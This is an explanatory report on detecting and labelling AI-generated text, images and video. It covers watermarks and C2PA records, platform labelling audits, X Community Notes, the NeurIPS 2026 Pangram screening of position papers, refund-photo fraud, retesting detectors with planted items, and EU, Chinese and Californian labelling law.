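Updating a detector also doesn't correct decisions already made with the old version. A platform can run its stored images through the new version, but a teacher who has graded and returned an essay is unlikely to check it again.

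### Watermarks and signed metadata

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator adds to its output. One common design for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division for each word, and nudges the model towards words in one half. Someone who writes 200 words without the key will pick about 100 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that average, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach it by chance.

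Better writing doesn't stop a watermark from working, because a more capable model can produce the same pattern. In terms of the earlier bound, the watermark deliberately maintains a difference between AI text and human text that only someone with the key can measure. But a short text contains too few words for a reliable count, and heavy rewriting weakens the pattern.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies and news organisations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the record lists a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file, so software can detect changes to either. Cameras can sign real photographs in the same way, and Leica sold the first consumer model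 to do so in October 2023.

A watermark test has a false positive rate, however small, whereas a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this record. The signature is only as trustworthy as the signer and the software that checks it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) found that someone could replace the time stamp on a C2PA record without detection. It also found that some checking programs accepted signatures from keys already known to be compromised, partly because the standard, to protect privacy, doesn't require programs to check for such keys.

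Signed metadata and watermarks work only if someone adds them, and people can run many open image models on their own computers, where no company can require a mark. Both can also be lost later. Screenshots, file conversion and most uploads strip signed metadata, often unintentionally. Watermarks survive more of this handling because they are part of the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore recommends using the two together, with a watermark that points to a stored copy of the signed record in case the original is lost.

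### How marks fare on social media

Large AI companies are increasingly marking their content at its source. OpenAI already attached C2PA records to its images, and The Verge Today (2026) reports that the company now also embeds SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

Many marks never lead to a label that viewers can see. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts on social media in a 2025 audit and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the labelling as inconsistent even on LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best.

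Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* attributes this mismatch to the kind of metadata Meta uses, which those three platforms evidently don't read. Metadata can also be lost before upload. In Indicator's tests, saving an AI video on a laptop was enough to remove it.

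People can also check a file themselves if the relevant company offers a detector. In August 2026, Indicator found public detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one. TikTok's detector looks for both C2PA records and invisible watermarks. According to EBU Spotlight, TikTok warns that the detector may miss content with stripped metadata or a damaged watermark, and content made before the company introduced these marks.

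A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and half of those still carry a readable mark. Of the 900 unmarked pictures, 100 are AI-generated, or 11%, compared with 20% of all the pictures. If 95% of the AI-generated ones kept their marks, only 10 of the 810 unmarked pictures would be AI-generated, or about 1%.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms could discourage people from removing marks only by treating unmarked content as suspicious. Real photographs would then need marks too, and most existing photographs have none.

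## Oversight that depends on people recognising machine output

Some rules take effect only after a person or a program recognises something as machine-made. Volunteers on X can't correct an AI video that none of them suspects, and a conference can't reject a paper for being AI-written if it takes the paper for human work. How well these rules work depends partly on which generators people use, and the people in charge usually can't tell when that changes.

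### Volunteers on X

The volunteers who write Community Notes, which X introduced in 2021, also rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if raters who differ politically agree that it is helpful. Chrysidis and colleagues compared notes on AI content with notes on edited material and on genuine pictures or footage with a false description.

| Type of post | Median hours to first note | Posts on which raters agreed about a note |
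|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Edited video | 9.8 | 29.9% |
| AI video | 11.3 | 36.2% |
| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| Edited image | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| AI image | 11.7 | 30.5% |

AI videos took over two hours longer than miscaptioned videos to get a first note, but raters then agreed more often. AI images took about as long, and raters agreed hardly any more often.

The delay matters because AI posts spread unusually far. Among posts with notes, AI images were on average 56% more common in the most popular 1% than overall, and AI videos were 25% more common. An analysis cited by Chrysidis and colleagues found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X extended Community Notes to all users, probably because the notes came too late.

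These waiting times leave out fakes that nobody recognised, so the typical wait for an AI video is longer than 11.3 hours, and some videos never get a note. This omission may also inflate the agreement figure, because if volunteers mostly write notes about obvious fakes, other volunteers will find those notes easy to accept. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws and outside checking tools help raters agree. Even so, raters reached no agreement on nearly two-thirds of the AI videos that had notes.

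The tools can also become outdated. Nearly half of all mentions of particular AI systems in notes on images refer to Grok, often by linking to its answers. In the test on images from X, a version of Grok identified fewer than half of the AI images from late 2025.

### A conference that rejected 178 papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026, authors in this track could use AI for research but had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers enforced this rule with Pangram, the commercial detector that Nakajima and Mizuno later tested (NeurIPS, 2026).

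Pangram splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and scores the paper by the share it flags. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the submissions. The organisers worried that a few AI sentences could get a whole passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. This cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. It also made AI papers easier to miss. All ten position papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test scored at least 70%, but only seven reached 90%.

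Pangram was also tested on different kinds of AI editing. GPT-5.5 was given passages from ten papers published in 2022 and changed them in various ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. When the model completed a human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if AI had written 20% of the text or less.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Submissions | Outcome |
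|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejection |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one above this score | 79 | Rejection |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejection |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors could prove compliance |

The first three rows total 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. The third row is hard on authors whom Pangram wrongly flags, because those who truthfully deny using AI face a lower threshold than those who admit to it. False flags are probably rare. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference scored 50% or more, although that result is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Pangram's single false flag in 5,000 abstracts suggests a much lower rate.

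For the other 123 papers, authors had to provide a version history that showed the text before AI edits, just after them, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its changes. The published policy hadn't told them to keep such records. The organisers put the burden of proof on authors because organisers often can't tell careful use of AI from careless use, and they thought it wrong to leave the work of finding out to the research community.

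Other venues give detectors a smaller role. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the ICLR conference uses them in 2026 only to flag papers for senior reviewers to examine more closely. Nakajima and Mizuno note that the journal PNAS Nexus also lists Pangram among its screening tools.

The NeurIPS organisers tested Pangram only on text from OpenAI's models, so their checks give little evidence of how well it detects text from other companies' models. The same version of Pangram later missed 79.8% of abstracts that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten. Full papers give a detector more text than abstracts do, but a conference that repeated the NeurIPS procedure without new tests could still miss most authors who used such a model.

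### What a correct flag is worth

Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, considers whether a conference should reject flagged papers even if the detector is almost never wrong. Some authors leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, while others work out their own ideas and have AI phrase them. A detector flags both groups. If B is the first group's share of all authors and C the second's, the share of flagged papers that come from the first group is about

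B / (B + C)

Suppose that rejecting an acceptable paper costs f and accepting an unacceptable one costs m. Rejecting on the flag alone then makes sense only if that share is greater than

f / (f + m)

With B at 40%, C at 20% and f twice as large as m, both sides equal two-thirds, so the decision could go either way. If C is 25% instead, only 62% of flagged papers come from authors who outsourced their thinking, which is too few to justify rejecting a paper on the flag alone. Jessica chose these numbers for illustration and doesn't know the real ones.

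The NeurIPS rule covered both groups, since it banned AI writing regardless of whose ideas it expressed. The model is about whether such a rule removes the papers that organisers want to be rid of. The detector's true positive rate cancels out of the first formula as long as it is the same for both groups and false flags stay rare. If an ageing detector went from catching 95% of AI papers to catching 20%, its flags would therefore be just as trustworthy, and organisers who investigated only flagged papers would see no sign of the decline.

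### Student essays

Examiners in a supervised test can spot AI-written answers more easily than teachers who mark homework. Hao points out that a standardised test has fixed questions and time limits, and that its organisers have plenty of genuine answers for comparison. The organisers can also have a model write, say, 200 essays on each question, then look for long passages that match a candidate's answer. This works only if there are few questions and the organisers know them in advance. They probably also need to add new essays whenever candidates start using a model with a different style.

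Test software can also record how a candidate writes. People pause, type in bursts, go back and revise. These patterns are missing when someone pastes in an essay, and very different when someone retypes an AI essay by hand. Unlike the words a model overuses, they don't depend on its prose style, so a new text generator shouldn't make them obsolete. A program that imitates human typing might, and the method doesn't work for essays written outside the test software.

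Homework often combines student and chatbot writing, as when a student rewrites a chatbot's draft or has a chatbot polish their own. Hao concludes that no general method can reliably identify such mixed texts. Even with a better detector, the teacher would still have to decide how much help is too much.

### Evidence, refunds and identity checks

In many small disputes over damaged goods, the person judging the claim relies on photographs and rarely sees the object itself. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit as evidence, such as spoiled food, dented cars and torn clothing. GPT-4o described each one in detail, and six image generators made a new picture from the description. The researchers asked GPT-4o to include ordinary imperfections, such as poor lighting, because polished pictures would have been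 easy to recognise as AI-generated.

The 136 members of the public who took part were right 64.8% of the time overall. On pictures from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than chance. They had only the pictures to go on, whereas a court can also question the person who took a photograph and hear from the other side.

On the same test, four general-purpose AI models never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If a fifth of the photographs in a refund queue came from that generator, 19% of those that passed the check would still be fake, compared with 20% before it. An insurer who looked only at complaints from honest customers would have no reason to doubt the system, because it would not have flagged any of their photographs.

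People and models mostly made different mistakes, which is one reason Tan and colleagues recommend using both, along with provenance marks. The benefit is small for the hardest pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person and a model together would catch about 52% (1 − 0.515 × 0.941) of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, compared with 48.5% for the person alone. Adding a second model would help even less, because the four models tended to miss the same pictures.

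Courts have caught some fakes. Tan and colleagues cite a Californian court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised those who submitted it. Such cases can't show how often courts are fooled, because they don't include the fakes that succeed. In reports of refund scams, platforms admitted they couldn't tell whether customers' pictures of rotten or broken goods were AI-generated.

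Remote identity checks have the same weakness if they rely on a face or voice. In the experiments described earlier, cloned voices passed as real, and having genuine photographs for comparison helped people only a little. Those experiments used recordings and still pictures. A live check can also ask the person to move or answer questions, so its failure rate could be quite different. A bank that calls the customer back on a number it already holds, or requires a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone, doesn't have to judge whether the voice sounds human.

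### Why failures go unnoticed

The two kinds of error fall on different people.

| Scheme | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Misled viewers and anyone the fake depicts | The person who posted a real picture |
| Conference screening | Reviewers, editors and competing authors | The rejected author |
| Student essays | Honest students and those who rely on the grades | The accused student |
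| Refunds and courts | The seller, insurer or opposing party | The honest claimant |
| Identity checks | The person impersonated and their bank | The customer locked out of an account |

Authors and students who are wrongly accused of using AI know the accusation is false and have good reason to complain. But a reviewer may never find out that a paper was AI-generated, and its author won't tell anyone. Complaints therefore give organisers a rough idea of their false positive rate but almost no idea of how much AI-generated work they miss.

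Counting flags doesn't help either, since a drop in flags can look like less AI use when the detector is missing more AI text. If AI has rewritten 300 of 1,000 abstracts, Pangram would flag about 280 of them at its miss rate for GPT-5, but about 61 at its miss rate for Muse-Glimmer.

Conjointly's surveys and the experiments with StyleGAN2 faces showed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so people may not notice when they get worse at recognising machine output.

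Screening can also be unfair because detectors miss some people's AI writing more often than others'. If a detector lags behind new model releases, two authors who break the same rule will be treated differently depending on which model each used. Nakajima and Mizuno observe that earlier research on fairness has concentrated on whose human writing detectors flag, with much less attention to whose AI writing they miss.

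### Knowing the origin and judging the content

Recognising that a machine made something doesn't show whether it is true, useful or harmful. In the collection of noted posts from X, 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos were genuine material with a misleading description, so a perfect AI detector would have flagged none of them. One volunteer exposed an AI picture of a building by comparing it with satellite images of the supposed location, a check that would have worked just as well on an old photograph from another city.

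| Task | What the overseer needs to know | Does someone have to recognise machine output? |
|---|---|---|
| Grading an essay as proof of skill | Whether the student did the work | Yes, unless the school supervises the writing |
| Enforcing a ban on AI writing | Whether a person wrote the text | Yes, unless authors supply reliable drafts |
| Reviewing a scientific claim | Whether the claim is correct | No |
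| Correcting a misleading post | Whether the event happened as described | Often not |
| Deciding a damage claim | Whether the damage is real | It helps, but inspecting the object is better |
| Checking a caller's identity | Whether this is the right person | Only if the check relies on a face or voice |

Under ICLR's policy, false claims and invented references are violations whether or not the author used AI. A reviewer can look up a reference without having to decide whether AI wrote it, and that check will still work when a new model comes out.

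Checking content takes time, and the NeurIPS organisers argue that authors who submit unverified AI text leave that work to reviewers. A detector takes seconds, so organisers may use it as a first filter even where they care mainly about quality. This is reasonable while AI writing is a sign of careless work. If careful researchers increasingly let AI do their phrasing, the filter will remove more good papers, even if it detects AI text as accurately as before. Jessica considers the large number of questionable papers the bigger threat for now, but also warns that authors may put their effort into removing dashes and stock phrases instead of improving their research.

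### What human judges can still add

People know things about a situation that aren't in the file. A teacher may have read a student's earlier work, and an insurer can ask why a photographed parcel has no address label. Chrysidis and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models accepted a fake picture of former president Joe Biden that specialised detectors caught. The researchers suggest that the scene looks plausible to anyone who doesn't recognise him. Someone who follows the news might have doubted it at once.

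The skill of practised readers, such as Russell's five experts, is another strong reason to keep people involved. But such readers are hard to find, and having several of them read every submission would be expensive.

People who use AI carelessly also leave signs that anyone can recognise, such as a chatbot's opening remark above an essay. These signs are becoming a weak basis for oversight. Nakajima and Mizuno found conversational opening or closing remarks in only 349 of 91,953 AI rewrites (0.4%), although they had told the models to return only the abstract. Such a remark is excellent evidence of AI use, but readers can conclude very little from its absence.

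A person's suspicion that an item is AI-generated is therefore worth checking against other evidence. It is a bad basis for a final decision if they have seen only the item, particularly if they have never learned which of their past judgements were right.

### Retesting and planted items

Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector at every model release, on text from both new and old versions. A conference or school can also plant items of known origin among real submissions and count how many the system catches. This tests the whole procedure, including the threshold and the people who act on the flags, which a supplier's benchmark does not.

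Small tests are enough to reveal a sudden collapse in a detector's accuracy on AI-generated items. Suppose a detector normally catches 95% of them, and an organiser plants ten items from each new model and investigates if the detector catches five or fewer. If the detector were still working normally, chance would lead to an investigation in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. If its detection rate had fallen to 20%, more than 99% of tests would lead to one.

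A gradual decline is harder to detect. The same test would detect a drop from 95% to 85% only about 1% of the time, and a reliable test would need nearly 100 items. An organisation that can test only a few items per model is therefore likely to catch failures like the one on Muse-Glimmer but miss a gradual decline.

Planted items have to resemble what people submit. An essay straight from a chatbot is a bad stand-in for a human draft that AI has polished, and a clean image file is a bad stand-in for a screenshot. Organisers should also plant human-made items, or they may reward a system for flagging everything. Telling human judges the answers afterwards gives them feedback that their ordinary work never provides. A public platform can't easily use the method, because planting fakes among real posts would itself deceive viewers.

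Provenance marks and records of the work don't depend on style, which changes, but they work only if someone keeps them. A missing draft, like a missing mark, proves little, because the author may not have saved one. The organiser of a course or conference can announce beforehand that version histories are required, but it is harder to ask for one from a stranger who has posted a photograph.

Self-declaration takes even less effort, but it depends on people being honest or afraid of getting caught. NeurIPS required authors to state how they had used AI, then concluded it couldn't rely on their answers because so many submissions seemed to break the rule.

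### Labelling law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts four duties in it, two for providers that develop AI systems and two for deployers that use them. Providers must let people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, video and audio. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

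The marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December 2026. An amendment that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026 gave providers extra time to comply if their generators were already on the market before 2 August.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the exceptions. A private person who makes a deepfake for personal reasons doesn't have to label it, so many fakes on social media can lawfully lack a visible label, even though the generator should have added a hidden mark. Content from before 2 August needs no label either. Providers don't have to mark source code, or text that an AI tool has only helped to edit in standard ways.

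Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance or an editor has control over it, and someone takes legal responsibility for publication. A spelling check doesn't count as review. The law therefore accepts a responsible person's judgement of such text in place of telling readers about its origin.

Under one exception, a provider doesn't have to tell people they are talking to an AI system if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret this exception narrowly, which is wise because people who can easily recognise one generation of chatbots may not recognise the next.

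Deployers must give deepfakes a label that people can see or hear without special tools, no later than when those people first encounter the content. The hidden mark isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But before fining a deployer for an unlabelled deepfake, an authority has to establish that AI made or altered it. If the hidden mark is gone, that may again require a detector or other evidence.

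A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. Companies that don't sign it have to show by other means that they comply. The European Commission expects the code to need periodic updates, and its AI Office will review it at least every two years. A two-year interval may be short enough for labelling rules, but it would be far too long for a list of cues or a detector.

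China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata, and online platforms must check for the hidden labels. If a platform finds no hidden label and the uploader declares nothing, but the platform detects other traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI output. This step depends on detection, so it can fail unnoticed when a new generator leaves different traces.

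California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, let users add visible ones, and offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028.
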